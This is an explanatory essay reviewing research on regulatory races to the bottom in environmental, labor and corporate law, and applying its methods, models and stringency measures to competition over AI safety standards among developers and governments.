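# What research on environmental, corporate and labor races to the bottom teaches about measuring AI safety standards

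## What a race to the bottom is and what would show one

A race to the bottom is competition in which governments or companies weaken their standards in response to one another, until all have laxer standards than any would have chosen alone. The standards can concern pollution, working conditions, the duties of company directors or the safety of a new technology. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022), in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, trace the idea to the French statesman Jacques Necker, who outlined its basic logic in 1788. Social reformers and labor activists worried about such races in the nineteenth century, and their concern contributed to the creation of the International Labor Organization.

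Economists and political scientists have looked for races to the bottom over several decades and mostly found weak effects or none. Many people had expected strong races because the logic is simple. A factory owner who would save money under lax rules has a reason to move to them. A government that wants the factory's jobs and taxes has a reason to relax its rules, and its neighbors then have a reason to relax theirs. But when the economist Jeffrey Frankel surveyed the evidence on pollution in *The Environment and Globalization* (2003), he found little sign that openness to trade undermined environmental regulation in this way. For some kinds of air pollution, such as sulfur dioxide, the benefits of trade seemed if anything to outweigh the harm. Economists at the World Bank likewise judged that low labor and environmental standards usually give a country no significant competitive advantage.

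Frankel's result is an average across countries, which could easily hide a race among a few countries in one industry. Researchers with better methods later found effects in particular industries and places. So the early findings could mean either that races are rare or that the usual methods are poor at detecting them. The difference matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because many people now expect competition to weaken safety standards, but almost nobody has measured whether it does.

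### Patterns that resemble a race

Suppose inspectors in two neighboring states visit every factory four times a year, and ten years later they visit only twice. One state may have cut its visits to win factories from the other, which then cut its own visits in response. That would be a race to the bottom, but several other histories would produce the same figures.

Each state may have cut inspections for domestic reasons. If employers gained influence in both legislatures, both might have made cuts even with no neighbor to compete against. In the history of American antitrust law, the law against monopolies, local politics has been mistaken for a wider trend. The economic historian Naomi Lamoreaux, in *Antitrust Regulation*, an account of her own research, argues that scholars generalized too much from a few Northeastern states that had abandoned enforcement by the early twentieth century.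 Some other states stepped up enforcement in the same period. Lamoreaux attributes the difference to local politics, since big business was strong in the East, while farmers and other opponents of the trusts had more power on the plains.

A common shock could also explain the cuts. In a recession, both states might lose revenue and dismiss inspectors without either responding to the other. If states that do not compete with these two for factories cut their inspections at the same time and by about as much, competition is a poor explanation.

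Governments also imitate each other. A legislature may copy a neighbor's rules because they are already written and companies already know how to comply. The legal scholar William Magnuson calls the result *The Race to the Middle*. He argues that corporations ask for familiar rules, that compatible rules become more useful as more states adopt them, and that a state with mainstream rules is less likely to face federal intervention. Imitation can raise standards as well as lower them, and it can occur between governments that share no industry and so aren't competing.

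The hardest pattern to observe is a standard that never rises. Suppose both states began with two visits a year, new and more dangerous machinery arrived, and each government held back from adding visits because the other had not added any. Neither government weakened its standard, so this is not a race by the definition above, but competition still left both states with less protection than they wanted. *Stuck In the Mud?*, a 1997 paper on globalization and the environment, presents the hypothesis that competition for global markets slows improvements in environmental policy but seldom weakens it. Other scholars call this "regulatory chill", and some have argued that nobody can prove it, because a researcher would have to count the rules that governments never made.

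Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi propose an indirect test for regulatory chill. If governments tend to improve their standards after their competitors do, then a lack of improvement among competitors can explain at least some of the cases where nothing happens. They also insist on testing separately for downward movement, because a race to the bottom implies that governments follow their rivals down, regardless of how they respond when rivals improve. Researchers studying labor standards had earlier combined the two directions, found that countries' practices moved with those of their competitors, and interpreted this as a race. With AI, the chill may be the more likely form of the problem, because many safety rules are new or do not yet exist, so there is often nothing to weaken.

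### Two conditions for a race

The broadest review of this research, by Lamoreaux and the sociologist Bruce Carruthers, grew out of a question Lamoreaux asked Barney Frank, then a senior member of the US Congress, at a conference in 2008. Frank had said that businesses were good at fending off proposed rules by claiming that the costs would force them to move elsewhere. Lamoreaux, who was in the audience, asked whether he and his colleagues had any way of assessing those threats. Frank answered that they needed scholars' help with just this sort of question.

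In the resulting survey, Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016), in *Regulatory Races*, state two conditions for a race. Firms must move across borders in response to differences in the costs and benefits of regulation. Governments, for their part, must shape their rules with the aim of affecting those moves. Carruthers and Lamoreaux reviewed research on labor, the environment, corporate governance, and banking and finance, and concluded that both conditions hold only in rare circumstances. Lamoreaux writes that this surprised them. Even the example that scholars cited most often, New Jersey's effort from 1889 to attract companies with permissive charters, turned out to be overstated. (The better-known case of Delaware has a literature of its own.)

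Carruthers and Lamoreaux found that political pressure within each place far more often produces a patchwork of different rules. They liken this to the sorting that the economist Charles Tiebout described, in which towns offer different mixes of taxes and services and people settle in the town that suits them. Where rules did converge, the usual cause was deliberate harmonization or imitation.

The two conditions are useful because each can hold without the other. Firms may move to places with laxer rules even though no government changed its rules to attract them. Much of the research on pollution havens, places whose lax rules draw in polluting production, studies this kind of movement, which cannot by itself establish a race. The reverse case is more troublesome because a legislator who believes an empty threat may weaken a rule even though no firm would have left. Someone who then counted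 relocations would find none and wrongly conclude that competition had not affected the rule. Frank's remark suggests that such threats worked on legislators who could not check them. The survey's finding that races are rare is therefore most convincing where researchers looked at both what governments did and where firms went.

### Separating cause from coincidence

To demonstrate a race, a researcher has to show that one government's standard fell because a rival's did. The main obstacle is endogeneity, which occurs when the outcome also affects the supposed cause, or when something unobserved affects both. For instance, counties with many factories have dirty air, which leads officials to impose strict rules. A researcher who compares counties will find strict rules and factories together, and may conclude that strict rules attract industry. In a race this problem is unavoidable, because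 each government is supposed to be reacting to the other. A researcher cannot tell from a correlation between their standards which government responded to the other, or how strongly.

Fixed effects partly solve this problem by comparing each place with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between places. A state with a deep harbor, for example, may have both strict rules and plenty of industry, because trade through the harbor brings factories and makes residents rich enough to demand clean air. With fixed effects, the researcher asks whether the state attracted fewer factories in years when its rules were stricter than usual. The harbor was there every year, so it cannot explain the difference. But a new highway that opened in the same year as a new rule could explain it. The method is also poor at detecting regulatory chill, because a state whose rules never changed adds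 nothing to the estimate of a rule change's effect.

An instrumental variable is a factor that changes the supposed cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. Suppose the chief factory inspector in one state falls seriously ill, and inspections there drop for a year. The illness has nothing to do with politics or business in the neighboring state, so if that state then cuts its own inspections, it is probably reacting to the drop. Researchers first estimate how much of the change in the first state's inspections the illness explains, then test whether the neighbor responds to that part. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi used a two-step method of this kind for labor standards. The method's weakness is that data can rarely show that the factor affects the outcome only through the supposed cause, so researchers have to argue for this case by case.

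Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group subject to a new rule with the change in a group that is not. Suppose a state tightens its smoke rule and factory openings fall from 50 a year to 40, while in a similar state with no new rule they fall from 50 to 45. The estimated effect of the rule is a loss of five openings, because the other five would presumably have been lost anyway. The estimate depends on two assumptions, that openings in both states would have changed by the same amount without the rule and that the rule did not affect the second state. The second assumption can fail when firms are mobile. If an owner moves one planned factory from the strict state to the other, the first state loses an opening and the second gains one, so the comparison counts the move twice.

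### Who might race in AI

An AI safety standard can be a law or a company's own policy. Many frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish a safety framework that sets out which dangers they test for and what they will do about them. For example, a company might commit to restricting access to a model once tests show that the model has reached a certain level of dangerous capability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research by an international group of experts, these frameworks differ in the risks they cover, how they define such thresholds and what happens when a model crosses one. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025. Most such commitments remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them legal requirements.

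Competition could weaken these standards at two levels. At the first, companies compete for customers and for the technical lead. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield gave an early account of the danger in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). If the largest reward goes to whoever develops a system first, each company can improve its expected place in the race by spending less on responsible development. Its rivals have the same incentive, and in the extreme case they all cut that spending until winning is barely worth it. Economists have since built formal models of the problem. For example, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci derive a race to the bottom from the advantages of moving first in *AI Safety and Competition* (2026).

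Governments compete for investment and for national advantage. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) collects statements in which officials and companies treat regulation as a handicap in a contest between countries. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which did not become law. Its supporters argued that without it the United States would lose an AI arms race to China. Chatham House, a London policy institute, has described the European Union as retreating from technology regulation, partly because of industry pressure and fear of an American backlash.

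These statements are evidence that officials think about rivals when they make AI policy, which is close to what Carruthers and Lamoreaux require of governments. They are weaker evidence of a race. A politician who wants less regulation for domestic reasons can cite China as a justification, and Abiri himself argues that the case for deregulation survives because it suits technology companies and politicians. Fear of an American backlash is a different mechanism, since it means yielding to pressure from a stronger government, and it would operate even if American rules were strict. There have also been threats to leave. In May 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI might quit the EU if regulations there became too burdensome. To show that such a threat weakened the rules, a researcher would need to know what European lawmakers would have done without it.

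The two levels also affect each other. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer repeated rounds of questions. Its 272 participants used a definition of competitive dynamics that covers both developers and "state-like actors". One participant wrote that race dynamics contribute directly to lobbying for deregulation. Another thought that companies could ease the race fairly easily, for example by forming a jointly owned insurer and policing one another through it, but was less sure about countries. These are individual experts' opinions, and nobody has yet quantified either claim.

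Unlike firms in the older cases, a frontier AI developer often sets its own standard, which affects almost every method of measurement. A steel company that dislikes a pollution rule has to move or persuade a government to change the rule, but a developer can loosen its own safety framework without relocating anything, and the decision won't show up in trade or investment figures. For AI, the two conditions are that customers, investors or staff move between developers in response to differences in their safety standards, and that developers set those standards with such moves in mind. Both may hold if a developer shortens its tests because it fears losing customers to a rival that releases models after less testing. A government that relaxes its rules to help domestic developers catch up with foreign ones can also join a race in which no company crosses a border.

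### How AI researchers already use these studies

Official assessments already compare AI with the older races. The first *International AI Safety Report*, which 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in January 2025, describes competitive pressure among developers. Training a leading model is very expensive (an estimated $40 million for GPT-4, according to the report), while answering one more query costs a few cents. Whoever leads can therefore serve a large market quickly, so a developer that could take the lead by cutting corners on testing has a strong incentive to do so. More broadly, the report states that theory and empirical studies have shown that firms in highly competitive markets tend to under-invest in safety when fixed costs are high, marginal costs are low and network effects are strong (meaning that a product becomes more useful as more people use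 it).

They cite four works for this claim. Two are about digital platforms. The third is a 1999 article by Gareth Porter on trade competition and pollution standards. Its title gives "stuck at the bottom" as an alternative to "race to the bottom", which raises the possibility of standards that fail to rise. The fourth is the labor study by Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi, whose result was the opposite of what the citation suggests. In two datasets covering most of the world's countries over almost thirty years, they found no sign that competition among exporters had set off a race to the bottom in labor standards.

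That study neither supports nor refutes the claim about AI developers. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi examined how countries treat workers when their exporters compete, not how much a company with high fixed costs spends on testing its product. They also caution that their result may not extend to other kinds of economic competition, such as competition for foreign investment. An example from early commercial aviation in the same passage is a closer parallel, because it concerns companies and the safety of what they sell. The experts write that airlines with thin profit margins sometimes cut corners on safety procedures.

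The experts' conclusion is more careful than their use of sources. They acknowledge that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market "are currently lacking" and say only that the theory and the research from other fields "suggest cause for concern". They add that a company that releases risky models could damage its reputation and lose its users' trust, so its long-term reasons to invest in safety may be stronger than one would guess from short-term competition alone. They also point out that other people bear many of the harms from AI, as with pollution. This makes a race harder to identify, because a developer with no competitors would have the same reason to spend too little on safety. The definition in the 2025 report adds to the difficulty. It covers any competitive scenario in which companies or countries put rapid AI development ahead of safety, so it would include a developer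 that had always preferred speed and had never reacted to anyone.

The corresponding passage in the latest edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, is shorter and more tentative. Firms that invest heavily in reducing risks "may face competitive disadvantages", for instance by losing market share while they carry out further tests. Countries may face a similar trade-off, particularly if they believe that others are not taking comparable measures. The works cited are now nearly all about AI. Several are formal models or research agendas, which can describe how competition would affect safety under given assumptions but provide no observations of its actual effects.

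## What models and laboratory experiments predict

A formal model specifies the conditions under which competitors would weaken their standards. Researchers can then check by observation whether those conditions hold, but no model can establish that a race is under way. Legal scholars and economists argued over these conditions in the 1990s, when debating whether American states could be trusted with pollution rules. The results of recent models of AI development depend on many of the same conditions.

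### Two states in a prisoner's dilemma

The textbook race to the bottom is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither defected. *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability* (Swire, 1996) describes two identical states that start with pollution standards at seven on a ten-point scale, the level that best balances clean air against the cost of pollution control. One state cuts its standard to four to win factories from the other. Its neighbor then makes the same cut to recover the lost jobs and taxes.

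The payoffs below are invented but have the structure of the dilemma. Each cell gives the net benefit to State One, then to State Two.

| | State Two stays at 7 | State Two cuts to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **State One stays at 7** | 10, 10 | 5, 12 |
| **State One cuts to 4** | 12, 5 | 7, 7 |

State One gains by cutting its standard whether State Two stays at seven (12 instead of 10) or also cuts (7 instead of 5). So both cut, and each ends up with 7 instead of 10, with as many factories as before but dirtier air. A national minimum standard of seven would prevent this.

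In this story, the total number of factories is fixed, so one state can gain factories only by taking them from the other. If laxer rules also led companies to build new factories, the resulting higher wages would make up for some of the harm from pollution.

### When competition does no harm

*Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* (Oates and Schwab, 1988) models communities that compete for capital, the money investors put into factories and machines. Each community sets a tax on capital and a limit on pollution. Laxer limits attract capital, which raises wages, but residents then breathe dirtier air. If the workers in each community are alike and the majority decides, the communities choose what is best for society as a whole. They set the tax on capital at zero, apart from a charge for services such as fire protection, and tighten the pollution limit until a little more clean air is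 worth exactly what it costs residents.

Some simplified algebra shows why no race develops. Let *f*(*k*, *e*) be a community's output per worker, where *k* is capital per worker and *e* is the pollution it allows per worker. Investors can earn *r* on each unit of capital elsewhere and pay a local tax of *t*, so they invest until one more unit adds *r* + *t* to output. Residents receive the wages and the tax revenue, which together come to *f*(*k*, *e*) − *rk*. If the community allows slightly more pollution, their income changes by

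*f*ₑ + *t* × (d*k*/d*e*).

The term *f*ₑ is what the extra pollution adds to output directly, and the rest is the tax on the capital that moves in. When *t* is zero, investors receive everything that the last unit of capital adds, so the community gains nothing by attracting that unit from a neighbor and only weighs more output against dirtier air. When *t* is positive, each new unit of capital brings in tax revenue, so the community has a reason to attract it by setting rules that are too lax. When *t* is negative, the community subsidizes capital, so each new unit costs it money and its rules will be too strict.

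The efficient result needs several assumptions:

- Capital moves freely, while workers stay where they are.
- Each community is too small to affect what capital earns elsewhere, and doubling all inputs doubles output.
- Pollution stays inside the community that allows it.
- Officials know how a rule will affect investment, wages and the air, and how much residents care about each.
- Officials do what residents want.

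The legal scholar Richard Revesz used this result in 1992 to attack the case for federal minimum standards. He restated the argument in reply to his critics in *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation* (Revesz, 1997). He reasoned that states competing for industry are selling the right to locate there, and that competition between sellers is usually good for society. He accepted that states may sometimes act strategically, as in the dilemma, but argued that this could make rules too strict as easily as too lax. For example, a company with market power can extract a lax standard from a state, while a state with market power can hold out for a strict one. He also thought that if a federal minimum stopped states from competing on pollution rules, they might compete on taxes or other regulations instead.

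According to Swire, Revesz agreed that competition generally makes environmental rules less strict. But Revesz denied that this left people worse off, so a study that shows standards falling under competition doesn't settle their dispute.

Swire replied that the efficient result depends on assuming that no state bases its decisions on what other states do, which rules out a dilemma from the start. He also disputed the model's assumptions about officials, because nobody can calculate how many factories a laxer rule will attract, or how residents would trade wages against a small added risk of cancer. Swire expected officials' mistakes to lean toward laxity rather than cancel out, because the costs of a rule arrive early and fall on a few companies that can organize against it, while the benefits arrive late and are spread across many people. Bargaining adds to this bias, because a company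 knows its own profits better than officials know the value of clean air. The company will leave if officials demand too much but accept if they demand too little, so a mistake in its favor may never come to light.

Revesz replied to such critics that distinct problems should be named separately. Industry lobbying, for example, could weaken federal rules as easily as state rules. But Swire had pointed out that competition between states helps lobbyists, because a company's threat to move to another state is more believable than a threat to cut production at home. Officials may also wrongly believe that they are in a prisoner's dilemma and weaken their rules as a result, which fits Barney Frank's complaint that legislators could not check whether such threats were real.

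### Stuck at the bottom

The same payoff table can also produce regulatory chill. If both states start at a standard of four, a state that alone raised its standard to seven would see its payoff fall from 7 to 5. Neither state does so, although both would gain if they moved together. Porter (1999), in *Trade competition and pollution standards*, called this pattern "stuck at the bottom". In his account, poor countries begin with low standards and trade competition keeps them there. *Stuck In the Mud?* makes a similar argument, but it applies only where effective international cooperation is missing. This condition matters because, in the table, an agreement that binds both states would let them raise their standards together.

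Low standards in a poor country could also reflect what its residents want, an explanation that follows from the work of Oates and Schwab. Residents who earn little may prefer higher wages to cleaner air, and would choose a standard of four even without competitors. The indirect test that Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi propose for regulatory chill could help distinguish this preference from the effect of competition. Once competitors raise their standards, a government that competition had held at four should be willing to follow, while one that preferred four has no reason to.

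### Models of competing AI developers

In the model of Choi and colleagues, two companies each have an AI system that may be unsafe. Each can release its system immediately, or test it privately and decide later. An unsafe system causes a catastrophe, and the company pays for only part of the harm. Release reveals whether a system is safe, and the company can withdraw an unsafe one before it does further damage. A company that releases before its rival wins a larger share of the later market. The model also assumes that early release by itself loses money on average, so a company would release early only for what it gains later.

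The economists compare competition with what the two companies would do if they maximized their joint profit. When private tests reveal everything, an early release provides no new information, and joint profit is highest if both companies wait. But both may release early, each hoping to get ahead of the other. When tests reveal little and the two systems are so similar that either both are safe or neither is, the companies may release fewer systems early than would maximize joint profit. Each would like the other to go first, because the other's release would show whether its own system is safe without its having to release it.

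As the systems become more likely to be unsafe, the outcome shifts from premature release to too little entry. At still higher levels of danger, both companies wait, with or without competition. Premature release is more likely when the systems are similar, because a head start is valuable only if the rival's system also turns out to be safe. Under some conditions, waiting and rushing are both stable, and each company rushes only because it expects the other to. Two industries with identical incentives could therefore behave quite differently, which complicates comparisons between them. The model also assumes that companies can withdraw an unsafe system in time, which is an important assumption because some of the harms people fear from AI would be irreversible.

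Safety rules can backfire even when companies have no rivals. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Both can add safety, and customers pay more for a safer product. To see how a weak rule backfires, suppose, with invented numbers, that each point of safety in the final product earns each company $10, and that adding *s* points costs a company *s*² dollars. Without regulation, each company adds 5 points, so the product has 10 points and each company makes a profit of $75.

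Now suppose that a regulator requires only the specialist to deliver at least 9 points. The developer can then contribute nothing and leave the specialist to supply all 9. The developer makes $90 and the specialist $9, and the product is less safe than it was without the rule. If the regulator instead requires 6 points from the developer and 12 in the final product, each company makes $84 and safety rises. Each can afford to do more because the rule guarantees the other's contribution. Laufer and colleagues prove that a rule that binds only the specialist can backfire under fairly general conditions, provided that without the rule the developer would have invested something in safety and the specialist would have made a profit. A researcher who saw developers cut safety spending after a weak rule took effect could easily mistake this for a race to the bottom, although the two companies are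 partners.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of the incentive to race comes from competition. In his model, three developers each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making their systems more capable. Faster research improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize. It also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy the value of all three companies. A developer agrees to one more month of delay only if the month reduces the danger by more than a certain hurdle, which Gan derives as

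*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Here *N* is the number of developers, and *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount future income. The prize makes up a share *π* of the industry's total value, and *κ* measures how strongly a month's lead improves the odds of winning it. With Gan's values (*N* = 3, *r* = 0.25 percent, *π* = 0.5 and *κ* = 0.075), the hurdle is about 8.3 percent a month. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this. Another 0.5 points arise because each developer counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, which Gan calls the hazard externality. The contest for the prize accounts for the remaining 7.5 points. If one rule bound all three developers, the hurdle would be 0.25 percent a month, because nobody could get ahead.

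| What drives the developers | Computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 50% | 75% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 12% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 33% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

The contest's share of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule depends on which of the two forces one removes first. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap, while removing it second closes 39 percent. The average is 65 percent, which falls to 44 percent when Gan assumes a 25 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed.

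Gan describes these figures as an illustrative scenario, and they are weak evidence about actual companies. The 75 percent risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose the strength of the contest so that developers would spend half their computing power on capability research. This method attributes any speed not explained by the other forces to competitive pressure, even if developers moved fast because they thought a catastrophe was unlikely.

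The model also implies that a study of how companies respond to one another could miss a severe race. With Gan's baseline values, a small slowdown by one developer produces no response from the others, even though all three are racing. With a smaller prize, the others would speed up. When one developer slows all the way to the common-rule level, its rivals slow down too, from 50 percent to 35 percent of computing power. This achieves only 27 percent of the reduction in risk that a binding rule would bring.

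Competition also moves elsewhere in this model, as Revesz warned. If every developer must spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, the three raise their capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The risk still falls, but only to about 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule also limited their speed. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model it does not slow the race.

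### An experiment with an idealized race

Experiments let researchers observe, at least on a small scale, the competitive behavior that they assume in models. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as rival technology companies. Their main analysis covers 338 participants. In each round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The table shows what a player earned per round, in experimental units worth two pence each.

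| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split them. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out all earnings from the race. The risk rose in proportion to the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment.

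These rules give players an incentive to choose Unsafe. In a typical race of nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would each earn 59 units. Against such a rival, a player who chose Unsafe once would win the whole prize, with only a 10 percent risk of a setback even in the most dangerous treatment, and could expect about 99 units. If both players always chose Unsafe, each could expect only about 7 units in that treatment but about 61 in the mildest, slightly more than the 59 from mutual safety.

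Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. Participants were no more cautious when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, choosing Unsafe about 56 percent of the time in both cases. The rate was 64 percent in the mildest treatment, which the researchers added later. Participants' general appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, also did not predict Unsafe choices.

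The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that participants tended to follow their rivals. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who fell behind also chose Unsafe more often, which is the finding in the paper's title. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead.

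The evidence on falling behind is fragile. The effect is barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another that leaves out participants' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were if anything more likely to choose it again. The evidence that players followed their rivals is stronger, but it also weakens when the analysis gives each pair its own baseline, which lowers the ratio from 1.9 to about 1.3. The researchers warn against treating these associations as causal, so the word "drives" in their title is too strong.

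The experiment can show that ordinary people often respond to a rival's unsafe choice with one of their own when the rules reward speed. But the prize was worth £2 and the total bonus was at most £5, so it cannot show how a company would act with billions of dollars, its reputation and possible lawsuits at stake. Companies also decide through boards and safety teams, which might restrain a rash executive or push a reluctant one. Every participant had a rival, and without a group that developed the technology alone, the experiment cannot show how much of the unsafe behavior was due to competition. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI accident could harm rivals and the public.

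### The assumptions that decide the outcome

In the dilemma Swire describes, a company relocates when it would save more on compliance than it would spend on the move. Researchers have estimated both quantities from trade and investment data. But mobility alone does not cause a race. In Oates and Schwab's model, capital moves freely and standards remain efficient. For an AI developer, much of the burden of a safety test may be the delay. In Gan's model, a month's delay lowers a developer's odds against a rival by about 7 percent, and a year's by about 60 percent. Competition might therefore eliminate long tests but leave short ones in place.

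A state also has a reason to be lax if it can export its pollution, even when it is not competing for factories. Revesz reports that only two American smokestacks were taller than 500 feet in 1970, but more than 180 were by 1985. Tall stacks helped states meet federal air standards by sending their pollution downwind to other states. AI companies can similarly leave others to bear much of the harm they cause. In Choi and colleagues' model, better liability rules can correct for this, but competition may still lead companies to release systems early.

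The reward for being first may be the most important assumption, and it is among the least certain. When Gan halves the strength of the contest, developers cut their capability research from 50 to 8 percent of computing power, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent. When he doubles the strength, research rises to 95 percent, the highest level the model allows. Researchers could study what determines this strength, such as how readily customers leave an early leader for a better product.

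Finally, competitors can respond only to what they see or believe about one another. Participants in the experiment saw their rival's choice, progress and accumulated risk after every round, so they could match an unsafe choice as easily as reward a safe one. AI developers know much less about one another's private tests. A company might shorten its own tests because of a false rumor that a rival had done so, and measuring the rival's actual standards would not explain why.

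## Measuring how strict a standard is

To find out whether a government or company weakened a standard, a researcher must first measure its stringency, or how demanding it is in practice for those it binds. Stringency depends on whom the rule covers and how it is enforced, as well as on its text. A limit of ten tons of sulfur dioxide a year is a heavy burden for a coal-fired power plant and none for a bakery, and it may burden neither if inspectors never visit.

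Brunel and Levinson (2016) argue in *Measuring the Stringency of Environmental Regulations* that conceptual problems are a harder obstacle to measuring strictness than missing data, which researchers often treat as the problem. They conclude that few existing approaches come close to the ideal of a single workable measure with a basis in theory. The choice of measure can also affect what a study finds. Galeotti et al. (2020) list the measure used, along with samples and methods, among the main differences between studies of environmental policy.

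### Five kinds of measure

American studies have relied most on abatement costs, the money companies spend to reduce their pollution. The main source is a US Census Bureau survey of manufacturers, which Levinson (2001) describes in *An Industry-Adjusted Index of State Environmental Compliance Costs*. Comparable figures run from 1977 to 1994, except for 1987. Researchers usually divide a state's total by its output or employment. The result reflects enforcement as well as written law, since companies have little reason to spend money on rules they can ignore. But a rule so strict that nobody builds the factory produces no abatement spending. Some costs are also hard for companies to separate out, for instance when a new production line is both cleaner and more efficient.

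Counts of inspections and penalties measure enforcement more directly. Measuring enforcement matters in the United States because the federal government has handed states more of the monitoring and enforcement of pollution rules since 1980, and has complained that some states neglect it. Penalties are harder to interpret than inspections. If one state fines fifty factories and another fines five, the first may be stricter, or factories in the second may obey the rules because they expect to be caught.

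Environmental groups have rated the states too. In 1983 the Conservation Foundation combined 23 components, such as whether a state had a process for environmental impact statements, into a score from 0 to 63, using weights its staff chose. The *Green Index* of 1991 drew on 256 measures of policy and environmental quality. The League of Conservation Voters scores members of Congress on their environmental votes, and some researchers treat the average score of a state's members as a sign of local attitudes. Ratings like these can cover rules that cost manufacturers nothing, but they depend heavily on what each group decided to count.

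The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, has an index for comparing how strict environmental policies are across countries. *Measuring Environmental Policy Stringency in OECD Countries* describes how OECD economists scored selected policies, mainly on climate and air pollution, and combined the scores. The original index covered most member countries from the 1990s to 2012, and Kruse, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2022) updated it in a paper with the same main title. The original correlates fairly well with surveys of how strict people think the rules are and with measures that use environmental outcomes, but it includes little information about rules on water or waste.

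In an earlier paper, *Measuring Environmental Regulatory Stringency* (2013), Brunel and Levinson proposed a fifth approach, which uses emissions to measure strictness separately for each pollutant. If two states have the same industries and one emits half as much sulfur dioxide per dollar of output, stricter rules are a likely reason. With separate measures, researchers also don't have to decide how many tons of sulfur dioxide are as bad as a ton of mercury. However, emissions depend on prices as well as rules. Power companies that switch from coal to gas because gas has become cheaper will emit less sulfur dioxide even if no law has changed.

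### Four obstacles

Brunel and Levinson call their four obstacles multidimensionality, simultaneity, industrial composition and capital vintage.

Environmental regulation is multidimensional because governments regulate many pollutants in many ways, and can tighten one rule while relaxing another. *The impact of environmental regulation on innovation and international competitiveness* (2024) notes that the OECD's work distinguishes market-based policies, other regulations and support for clean technology. If a country relaxes its emission limits and increases its research subsidies, its composite score might stay the same even though polluters face lighter rules. Whether its policy has become laxer overall depends on how much weight each part deserves, which more data cannot settle.

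Simultaneity is a form of endogeneity in which two variables affect each other, as when dirty air leads to strict rules that then make the air cleaner. Levinson gives the example of Los Angeles, which had both the most polluted air in the United States and the toughest emissions standards. A researcher who judged its rules by its air quality would have ranked them among the laxest. Spending on pollution equipment can make rules look stricter than they are. Companies buy most of this equipment when they build or expand, so a booming state records high spending even if its rules are ordinary. Levinson therefore counts only the cost of operating the equipment.

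The mix of industries affects any measure that averages across companies. Companies in a state full of pulp mills will spend more on pollution control than those in a state full of envelope makers, even under identical laws. If the mills then close or move abroad, the state's average spending falls even though no rule has changed. This is a serious problem for studies of trade.

Capital vintage refers to the age of factories and machines. Many states apply stricter standards to new sources of pollution than to existing ones. Suppose a new factory must spend $1 million a year on pollution control and an old one $200,000. The average cost is $840,000 in a state where eight of the ten factories are new and $360,000 in a state where only two of the ten are, even if both states have the same law. Vintage can also hide a real change, because a state that relaxes its rules for new factories will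 see little effect on average costs until companies have built many of them. Levinson had checked for this bias in data on individual plants and found it small. Plants built in the previous five years spent slightly more than similar older ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### An index that adjusts for industry

Levinson's index deals mainly with industrial composition. He compared what manufacturers in each state spent on pollution control with what they would have spent if every industry had matched its national average. In simplified notation, the index is

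*I* = *a* / Σ(*s*ᵢ × *c*ᵢ).

Here *a* is the state's actual abatement cost per dollar of manufacturing output, *s*ᵢ is the share of that output from industry *i*, and *c*ᵢ is the national abatement cost per dollar in that industry. A value above 1 means the state's manufacturers spent more per dollar of output than the same industries did nationally, which suggests stricter rules.

Suppose paper makers nationwide spend 3 cents per dollar of output and machinery makers spend 0.2 cents. In a state where each industry produces half the output, the predicted cost is 1.6 cents. If companies there actually spend 1.2 cents, the index is 1.2 divided by 1.6, or 0.75. In another state, paper makes up a tenth of output and machinery the rest, so the predicted cost is 0.48 cents. If companies there spend 0.6 cents, the index is 1.25. Companies in the first state spend twice as much per dollar of output,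 but its rules appear to be laxer.

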